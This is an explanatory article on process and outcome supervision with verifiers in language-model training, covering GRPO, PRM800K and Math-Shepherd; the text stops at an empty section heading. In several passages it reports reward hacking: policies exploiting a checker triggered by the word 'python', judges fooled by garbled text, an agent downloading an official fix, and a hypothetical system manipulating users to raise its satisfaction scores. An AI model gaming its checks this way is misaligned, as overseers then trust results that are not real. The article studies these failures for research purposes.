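# Verifiers inside AI training: supervising the steps and supervising the result

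## How a verifier's judgment becomes a training signal

A verifier is anything that judges an AI model's output. It can be a few lines of code that compare an answer with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a person, or a second AI model. Developers can use its judgments to train the model, or leave the model unchanged and use them to select or repair its output. Feedback on only the finished result is called outcome supervision, and feedback on each step toward it is called process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Training on automatically checked results has since become a main method for improving the reasoning of language models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,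 2026), a survey of 58 studies on what happens when the checker is wrong.

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the parameters to make some continuations more probable and others less. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and scoring, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing what to write or do next. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to the final result. A step is a part of the attempt that can be judged by itself, such as a line of reasoning, a command in a formal proof or a call to an outside tool. The reward is the number that represents a judgment, often 1 for right and 0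 for wrong.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on training language models, reduces the update to the product of a direction and a score. The direction is the way to move the parameters to make an action more probable, and the score measures how good the action was. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. The score is calculated from the verifier's judgment.

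### A right answer from wrong steps

Four friends each buy a 7-dollar ticket, share a 12-dollar pizza and split the total equally. How much does each pay? The tickets cost 28 dollars, the total is 40, and each friend pays 10. Suppose a model writes this instead:

1. The tickets cost 4 × 7 = 26.
2. With the pizza, that makes 26 + 12 = 40.
3. Each friend pays 40 ÷ 4 = 10.

Line 1 comes out 2 too low and line 2 adds 2 too much, so the errors cancel. Outcome supervision compares the final answer, 10, with the answer key and gives the attempt full reward. Process supervision marks line 1 as wrong.

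Line 3 is hard to label because its division is correct. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake and labelled every step from there on as incorrect, so each label shows whether the steps so far are correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave no feedback past the first error, to make the comparison between process and outcome supervision fair. For a sound solution, both kinds of supervision provide the same information. For a solution with a wrong answer, both reveal that there is a mistake, but only process supervision shows where it is. The ticket solution fits neither case because its outcome label is misleading.

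Such solutions are not rare on hard problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders checked the reasoning behind 117 correct answers to competition problems and found it sound in 49.6% of them. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Competition problems are probably among the worst cases, because a short final answer is often easier to guess than to derive. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways a model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. A model may compute x = −5 when the correct value is x = 5, on a question that only asks for |x|. It may check a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declare it true for every n. Or it may write the right expression after several invalid lines, without deriving it.

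If the developer cares only about the answer, the ticket solution is a success. Uesato and colleagues gave a reason to care about the reasoning even then. A simple check of the answer filters out bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but it misses bad reasoning that leads to a right one. The case for outcome supervision is mostly that it costs less. A program can check a final answer, but Lightman and colleagues had no simple way to automate checking the steps, so they paid people to do it.

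### What can serve as a verifier, and how it errs

A verifier can accept a wrong attempt (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). False positives lower precision, the share of accepted attempts that are right. False negatives lower recall, the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts.

Answer matching is the kind of verification that needs the least computation. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, using hand-written rules for equivalent forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule sets and found precision above 99% but average recall of only 86%. Recall fell further on answers from stronger models. Such rules can reject "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours", or 90° where it has 0.5π. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers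 accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found a checker that wrongly accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

For computer programs, the usual verifier is a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A wrong program passes if no test triggers its bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that these errors differ from random noise, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong programs every time. In its experiment on short Python exercises, weak tests inflated a small model's training reward by 8.37 points with no matching gain on held-out problems. Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) audited the 27.6% of that software-repair benchmark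 that models often failed, and found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the audited problems. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that models failed, but the audited problems alone put it above 16%.

Proof checkers come closest to certainty. Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable mathematical proofs, relies on a small core program, the kernel, to confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. The kernel can't confirm that the statement means what the problem's author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks of roughly 10,000 formalised problems, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or empty. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can change a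 problem without anyone noticing. A faulty translation may have contradictory hypotheses, which let a trivial proof pass, or make the statement false, so that no proof passes. Bugs can also let a proof bypass the kernel, as happened with at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026), an audit of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, identifies a defect in the kernel or its surrounding software as another way verification can fail.

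People can judge steps that no program can, but they disagree. Among the right-answer solutions from one of Uesato and colleagues' models, 2.1% were judged to have a reasoning error if both raters had to see the error, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large public set of human step labels, are wrong, although its source for the figure is a comment on the dataset's code page.

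Developers can also train a model to stand in for these judges. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole attempt is correct, and a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its checking before giving a verdict. Error rates vary widely, and verifiers differ in whether they more often accept wrong responses or reject correct ones. In the figures Gupta and Joshi collect, a scoring model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A language model that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some language-model judges approve a response containing only a colon. In Huang and colleagues' probes, empty characters and garbled text easily fooled every generative verifier,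 while verifiers that output only a verdict were much harder to fool.

A verifier's error rate, measured on a fixed set of outputs, is a poor guide to the harm it does in training, because training searches for whatever scores well. If a trick raises the score and the policy produces it often enough, the updates make it more common. Raising the verifier's score without doing the task better is called reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats it as a special case of the false positive and gives the example of a coding agent that downloads the official fix from the internet instead of writing one.

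Two experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that systematic errors in a verifier can do far more damage than random ones. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions at random, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards. When a checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy can learn to exploit such a checker by writing "python", but it can't predict which rewards will be flipped at random. It also failed to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Random errors can still do harm, since a Llama model in the same flipping experiment collapsed at 30%.

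### Where the judgment goes

The simplest use of a verifier in training is as a filter. The policy writes many solutions, the verifier discards the bad ones, and the developer trains the policy to imitate the rest. Shao and colleagues call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. A filter can also work line by line. In one of Uesato and colleagues' methods, the policy proposes 96 candidates for the next line, a PRM picks the best, the policy continues from there for at most 15 lines, and the finished solution becomes training data. Either way, the policy trains only on the selected text, so the rejected attempts don't affect its parameters.

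Training on preference pairs uses the rejected attempts as well as the accepted ones. The verifier picks the better of two attempts at the same problem, and a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of that attempt relative to the other.

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's judgment becomes the score for new attempts by the current policy, and bad attempts count against the behaviour that produced them. Shao and colleagues found that this worked better than a filter that also used new attempts from the current policy. They credited the graded rewards and penalties, which a filter lacks. However, the filter used answer matching and the reinforcement learning used a trained reward model, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of those rewards and penalties.

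A model can also receive a verifier's output while it is still working on a task. For example, a compiler's error message or a failed test report becomes part of the text the model continues from. This feedback doesn't change the model's parameters unless the developer later trains on the repaired attempts.

In best-of-N, the model writes N finished attempts and the developer keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. This does not train the policy. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models this way, using one fixed model at each scale to generate all the solutions. Their PRM scored a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so one doubtful step could give the whole solution a low score. Three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give about 0.16.

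A good best-of-N result is evidence about the verifier, but it's much weaker evidence that a policy would improve by training against that verifier. Picking among a fixed set of attempts exploits the verifier's errors far less than thousands of training updates do. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy on a fixed test and usefulness in training. They fine-tuned a small generative verifier until it beat the original on answers that the matching rules had not accepted, with precision of 0.73 against 0.68 and recall of 0.62 against 0.49. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier peaked at an average of 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original.

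### The GRPO calculation

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it. Reinforcement learning therefore measures each score against a baseline, and the difference is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model of about the policy's size just to estimate that baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, gets it from the policy's own attempts. The policy answers the same question several times, and the advantage of attempt i is

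A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts in the group (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and std is the standard deviation.

If the verifier accepts one of four attempts at the ticket problem, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the accepted attempt and 0.0625 for each rejected one. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. So the accepted attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If the verifier accepts three of the four, each success gets about +0.58 and the failure about −1.73, so the rarer result again gets the larger advantage in absolute terms. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training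 signal, which is why a later variant, DAPO, discards such groups.

If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the three bad attempts, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean and standard deviation both 0.5. The same arithmetic now gives the good attempt +1, down from +1.73, and the wrongly accepted one +1, up from −0.58.

Gupta and Joshi give the general rule for errors that strike at random. Before the division by the standard deviation, they shrink the average gap between right and wrong attempts by the factor

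J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

For the language-model judge on MATH-500, J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50, so about half the signal would remain. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below zero they train the policy in the wrong direction. The rule doesn't cover errors like the "python" one, which depend on what the policy writes.

### One score for every token

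Under outcome supervision, GRPO computes one advantage for each attempt and applies it to every token in that attempt. Suppose the one accepted attempt in the group of four is the solution with the cancelling errors. Each of its tokens gets an advantage of +1.73, including the 26 in "4 × 7 = 26". If a rejected attempt began correctly with 4 × 7 = 28 and then made a mistake when adding the pizza, the tokens in its correct first line still get −0.58. Training on this group therefore makes the model more likely to write 26 as the product and less likely to write 28.

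Over many problems, most such accidents should average out, because correct lines turn up more often in right attempts than in wrong ones. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing credit, Zhang (2026) calls uniform credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories. The approximation gets worse as attempts get longer. A grade-school word problem takes about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly on final answers, averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In an attempt that long, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 can lead to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions after it.

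Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of an attempt deserve reward or blame for its result, and feedback on steps is meant to solve it. In Shao and colleagues' step version of GRPO, a PRM scores every step. The method normalises those scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. For example, a group might contain two attempts of three lines each, one entirely right and the other wrong only in its last line. If the PRM gives 1 to a right line and 0 to a wrong one, the six scores have a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.373, so each right line has a normalised score of +0.45 and the wrong line has −2.24.

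| Tokens in | Right attempt, outcome reward | Flawed attempt, outcome reward | Right attempt, step rewards | Flawed attempt, step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | +1 | −1 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| Line 2 | +1 | −1 | +0.89 | −1.79 |
| Line 3 | +1 | −1 | +0.45 | −2.24 |

The error now receives the most blame, which is an improvement. But the two correct lines before it are still penalized, because their totals include the later mistake. Credit assignment therefore depends heavily on how the training method adds up the step scores, not just on the scores themselves.

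The training signal also depends on what a step's score measures, such as correctness or contribution. Zhang defines contribution as the difference in expected reward between taking the actual step and taking a substitute from the same starting point, under the same policy and verifier. A correct step can contribute nothing to the conclusion, like the intermediate fact 2 = 2 in Schiller's toy Lean proof. The annotators who marked first mistakes for Uesato and colleagues were judging correctness. The same team's outcome reward model estimated, after each step, the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. The change in that estimate from one step to the next is closer to a measure of contribution.

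## Human labels on each step: the GSM8K and PRM800K experiments

In 2021 the largest language models still failed many grade-school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 such problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The team estimated by rough extrapolation that a model that only imitated written solutions would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of them, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had.

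The OpenAI team got better results by adding a verifier. One model wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and a second model learned to predict the marks. For each test problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers kept the one that the second model scored highest. The pair, with 6 billion parameters in each model, slightly outperformed a single model with 175 billion. Two years later, in *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 81.5% with the help of a verifier and a large set of synthetic problems.

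The 2021 verifier was trained without step labels, but it scored a solution after every token and ended up more accurate than a version that gave one score at the end. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token helped it learn to evaluate the reasoning instead of memorising answers. In one of their hand-picked examples, it gave a low score to a solution with the right answer and a faulty explanation, although the labelling rule would have counted that solution as correct. Accuracy rose as the pool of candidate solutions grew to 400, then fell with larger pools. The team suggested that a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier would score highly.

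### Step labels on GSM8K, 2022

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the same dataset to test what supervising the steps would add. All their systems started from one language model with 70 billion parameters. They varied how they trained the policy and how they picked a final solution from 96 attempts.

The most outcome-based policy started with five worked examples in its prompt and trained, over several rounds, on its own solutions that had the right final answer. The most process-based policy learned by imitating the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Other policies combined imitation with later rounds of selection by the answer check, an outcome reward model or a PRM.

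Without a verifier, the researchers chose a final solution by majority vote, picking at random one of the attempts that gave the most common answer. With a verifier, they weighted each attempt's vote by the verifier's score and chose the highest-scoring attempt that gave the winning answer.

The GSM8K experiments measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. To measure trace error, human raters checked 200 right-answer solutions per system.

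| Policy training | Choice of final solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt, no training | Majority vote | 41.5% | not measured |
| Five worked examples in the prompt, no training | Outcome reward model | 27.8% | not measured |
| Answer check only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
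| Imitation, then answer check | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answer check only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then answer check | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Selection by outcome reward model, no imitation | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then selection by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
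| Imitation, then selection by PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the policy trained only on the answer check got 23.5% of answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for the policy trained by imitation. The answer check needed only one to four tokens of human labels per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution. But the policy trained on it used flawed reasoning in 19.8% of its right answers, compared with 11.4% for the policy trained by imitation.

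### Why the answers tied and the reasoning did not

In grade-school arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Filtering solutions by their final answers therefore removes most bad reasoning, and a policy trained on the rest learns mostly sound methods. Uesato and colleagues expected this to hold less well outside mathematics. For example, a system rated on user satisfaction might score well by manipulating its users.

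The second measure counts the bad solutions that pass the filter. The researchers printed one deliberately unflattering example, about a man who uses 6 face masks a day. To find how many he uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12. The answer check rewards this solution as much as a sensible one. Imitation, in contrast, trains the policy on the wording of every step in a human solution.

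A verifier also reduced reasoning errors, even when it had learned only from final answers. For the imitation-trained policy, choosing solutions with an outcome reward model instead of a majority vote cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. This is likely because the outcome reward model had learned something close to step checking. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it is easier for a model to learn to recognise correct steps than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's.

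Part of that gap probably arises because outcome labels depend on later mistakes. When a solution goes wrong at its last line, every earlier line is also labeled "incorrect", and no verifier can predict the mistake from the first line. But the researchers found the same ordering at the last step alone. At that step, the two kinds of label differ only if a solution reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, so the verifier did tend to judge the reasoning.

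The 2022 result is weaker evidence for human step labels than it first appears, because the large difference in trace error was between imitating human solutions and filtering on answers, and neither of those policies used step labels. The difference was much smaller when the researchers compared a verifier trained on step labels (the PRM) with one trained on answers (the outcome reward model). With the same imitation-trained policy, the PRM had 14.1% wrong answers and 3.5% trace error, and the outcome reward model had 14.8% and 4.4%. The gap in trace error is about two solutions out of 200. When the researchers also used the verifiers to select the training data, the outcome reward model had slightly lower error on both measures.

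The PRM's training set was also small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, so the researchers started the PRM from the parameters of the outcome reward model, which made the two verifiers closely related. The trace error of a policy given only five human-written solutions, all in its prompt, fell to 5.5% when an outcome reward model selected its training data.

All the trace-error figures are noisy, because raters often disagreed about whether a solution with the right answer contained a mistake. They agreed on 87% of solutions, but since most solutions were sound, much of that agreement could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The researchers printed five randomly chosen "flawed" solutions and thought that one of them, which an annotator had marked down for a blank line, was actually correct.

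### PRM800K and the choice of what to label

In May 2023 Lightman and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Cobbe, repeated the comparison with a stronger model and about 80 times as many step labels. They used versions of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human preferences, and problems from MATH, a dataset much harder than GSM8K.

Their annotators saw a model's solution one step at a time and labeled each step neutral, positive or negative. A neutral step is correct, appropriate and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress toward the solution. Any other step is negative. In the ticket problem, "there are four friends" would be neutral, "the tickets cost 4 × 7 = 28" positive and "the tickets cost 4 × 7 = 26" negative. So the labels recorded something about a step's contribution as well as its correctness. Annotators knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference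 solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them toward one method.

The first phase of collection produced only about 5% of the final data. Annotators rated several alternative next steps at each point, could write their own if all were bad, and then continued from a good one. Many alternatives were repetitive, and annotators spent a lot of time supervising long, uninteresting solutions, so the team changed the procedure. In the second phase, the model wrote the whole solution beforehand, and annotators stopped at the first step they rated negative.

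The result was PRM800K, whose training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many, the team moved 4,500 problems from the MATH test set into training and kept the remaining 500, chosen at random, for evaluation.

To choose solutions for labelling, the team looked for what they called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, because obvious mistakes add little to a verifier's training. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, and the annotator had to find it. The second phase ran for ten rounds, and after each round the team retrained the PRM on all the labels so far and used it to pick the next batch. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase ended in a correct answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, since most wrong solutions start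 out well.

In a smaller experiment, the team estimated that labeling convincing solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random ones. When they tried the repeated retraining at small scale, it was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so longer solutions tend to score lower. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36.

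They then had one fixed model, the generator, write up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. Each method picked one solution per problem, and they graded that solution by its final answer. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for the majority vote. The PRM led at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number increased.

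The same order held overall on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. With 100 candidates per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, and came out ahead overall only because it did better on the competition questions.

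These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the PRM had, while the PRM trained on solutions picked for their difficulty. Training the outcome reward model on the PRM's solutions would not have made the comparison fair either, because so few of them had right answers.

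### A large PRM in place of the annotators

A cleaner comparison needed many labelled datasets, and human labels were too expensive for that. The team therefore used their large PRM as the labeller and trained much smaller verifiers on its judgments. The base models for these had used roughly 200 times less computation in pretraining. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three kinds of verifier on the same solutions:

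- a PRM, with the large PRM's judgment of each step;
- an outcome reward model, with the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution;
- an outcome reward model, with an automatic check of the final answer.

The small PRM was the best at selecting solutions at every dataset size. Among the outcome reward models, the one trained on the large PRM's labels did noticeably better than the one trained on the answer check.

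The gap between the small PRM and each outcome model therefore measures something different. The answer check labels the ticket solution correct because its errors cancel, while the large PRM labels it incorrect if it detects the bad multiplication. An outcome model trained on the large PRM's labels therefore avoids most of these false positives, but unlike the small PRM, it isn't given the location of the mistake. An outcome model trained on the answer check isn't given the location either, and it also learns from wrong labels, so it falls further behind.

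Lightman and colleagues considered the smaller gap more relevant because they thought MATH made right answers from wrong reasoning unusually common, but they left the choice to the reader. The smaller gap is the better estimate of how much locating errors helps, but the larger gap is more relevant to a developer who has an answer key and is deciding whether to pay for step labels. The experiment used a model's labels, which may be more consistent than people's and so easier for another model to learn. If so, both gaps somewhat overstate the benefit of step supervision.

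This experiment also helps reconcile the 2023 result with the near-tie of 2022. Its curves suggest that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision outperforms it as the number of labelled solutions grows. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels. The harder problems probably mattered too. If most attempts at a problem contain an error, marking another attempt as wrong adds little information, but marking where it went wrong still helps. On GSM8K, an outcome reward model could learn to identify bad steps largely without step labels.

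### The missing training run and the safety claim

The 2023 experiments did not train a policy on step scores. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning on the generator a natural next step but deliberately left it out. The generator's only training on MATH solutions was a short round of imitation to teach it the line-by-line format, using solutions filtered by final answer.

The evidence on training from this period comes from the 2022 paper, where selecting steps with the PRM or with the outcome reward model produced almost identical policies. That PRM was trained on little data, and the policies learned by imitating selected steps instead of through GRPO's advantage-weighted updates. The result neither supports nor rules out a benefit from a PRM as strong as the 2023 one.

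Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is also safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, which makes the reasoning more likely to be interpretable. Outcome supervision rewards a proxy, which in the worst case a model learns to exploit. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Because their process reward model outperformed the outcome reward model, they described the tax as negative and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt process supervision.

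OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the work, went a little further, describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and saying that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. In this work, only the verifier learned from the step labels, whereas the announcement's description would fit reinforcement learning on step scores.

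So the claim rested on an argument about incentives and a measured advantage in picking right answers. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, the team did not measure whether the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound. Grading final answers can't settle that. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found right answers with flawed reasoning across different models, datasets and ways of generating solutions, and drawing more samples did not solve the problem. Uesato and colleagues had also cautioned that the written steps need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. In both texts, OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. The wider safety argument, about what a model has an incentive to do when people approve its individual actions, doesn't depend on these benchmark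 scores.

### What a human step label costs

Finding people who can label steps is a large part of the expense. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on four solutions each, and only 21 got at least three right. They later dropped four of those 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, which removed 21% of the labelled training data. Lightman and colleagues admitted only annotators who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and kept checking them with hidden control questions. The raw collection behind PRM800K has 1,085,590 labels, about a quarter of which were not used for training, either because they were collected for quality control or because the annotator could not complete the task.

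Labelling takes more time and money when the mathematics is harder. Thirty graduate students and 10 reviewers worked for two months on *MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset of errors in synthetic mathematical problems and answers, at a cost of about $50,000. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label solutions by leading 2025 models to problems from Olympiads and similar competitions. Labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, which is more than a century of full-time work for one person.

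These costs are why researchers are interested in Monte Carlo labels, which score a step by how often continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. People are still useful for checking verifiers trained on these labels. ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step, uses labels from human annotators.

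## Step labels without human annotators: Math-Shepherd and its successors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human annotator with a language model that tries to finish the solution. If this model, the completer, can get from a given step to the right answer, the method counts the step as good. People need to supply only problems and an answer key. The labelling works like this:

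1. A model writes a step-by-step solution.
2. A program cuts the solution off after one step, and the completer writes N continuations from there, each ending in an answer.
3. The program compares those answers with the key. The step's soft label is the share of right answers. Its hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 if none is.
4. The program does the same for every other step, and a PRM learns to predict the labels.

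The team set N to 8 and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained on the hard labels mostly for convenience, because an ordinary language model can learn to output one of two tokens without changes to its design.

The resulting PRM chose a correct solution for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems when picking among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. The three methods scored within two points of each other when a stronger model wrote the solutions. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had left out. PPO with the PRM's step scores raised the MATH accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%, while PPO with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

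More surprisingly, Math-Shepherd found that its PRM was better at picking MATH solutions than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Its training set was four times as large and came from open models like those being tested, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K. So the result does not show that the automatic labels were more accurate.

### What counts as a good step

Take the ticket problem again, and suppose that a completer starting from the bare question gets it right in 4 of 8 tries. A model then writes:

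1. The tickets cost 4 × 7 = 28.
2. The total is the tickets plus the pizza.
3. That makes 28 + 12 = 50.

After these steps, 6, 6 and then 1 of the 8 continuations reach the right answer.

| Step | Valid? | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.625 |

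Validity is a property of the step itself, whereas the soft label measures how often one particular completer reaches the right answer after that step. The change in the label from the previous step measures how much the step raised or lowered that success rate. Line 2 is valid and has a high soft label, but it does not raise the success rate. A correct but unexplained guess would raise the rate a great deal without being a valid deduction.

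Line 3 is wrong but still gets a hard label of 1, because the completer redid the sum correctly in one continuation. This kind of error becomes more likely with more continuations. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 19% with 4 continuations, 34% with 8, and 96% with 64. Valid steps can also be mislabeled. On a hard problem where the completer succeeds from a valid step only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all 8 continuations fail and the step gets a 0.

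Math-Shepherd checked 160 steps of GSM8K solutions by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate. As the number of continuations grew, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. But Math-Shepherd built its actual dataset with a 7-billion-parameter completer, and more than half of the dataset is solutions to harder problems, so its labels are probably less than 86% accurate.

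### Rewarding the change instead of the level

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) rewards a step for progress, meaning the change it makes in the success rate, rather than for validity. They argue that step rewards exist to produce more correct final answers, and that a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds one. Scoring a step by the success rate itself gives it credit for the steps before it. A search that can keep only a few partial solutions may then keep a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising start, and drop one that raised it by 0.20 from a poor start.

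Their reward for step t is

Q_policy(t) + α × [Q_prover(t) − Q_prover(t − 1)]

where Q(t) is the chance of reaching the right answer after step t, and α sets the weight of progress. The prover is the model that writes the continuations for the progress term, and it has to differ from the policy. The standard reinforcement learning update already computes the policy's own advantages, so adding them again would give the same update as the outcome reward alone.

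A very strong prover doesn't help either. It succeeds after good and bad steps alike, so its success rate barely changes from one step to the next. Setlur and colleagues looked for provers in between, such as the policy with four tries and a perfect judge to pick the best one. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 5% after another, this prover succeeds 34% and 19% of the time, which makes the two steps easier to tell apart. With 32 tries, however, the prover succeeds nearly 100% of the time after both a step where the policy succeeds 50% of the time and one where it succeeds 30% of the time.

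The team tested this on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Search guided by the combined reward was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, the combined reward beat an outcome reward model by more than 7% and needed about a sixth of the training samples, though this excludes the computation spent on continuations. Earlier automatic PRMs had gained only 1% to 2% over outcome reward models. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the 9-billion-parameter policy, so the method doesn't simply copy a stronger teacher.

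### Testing whether a verifier can find the error

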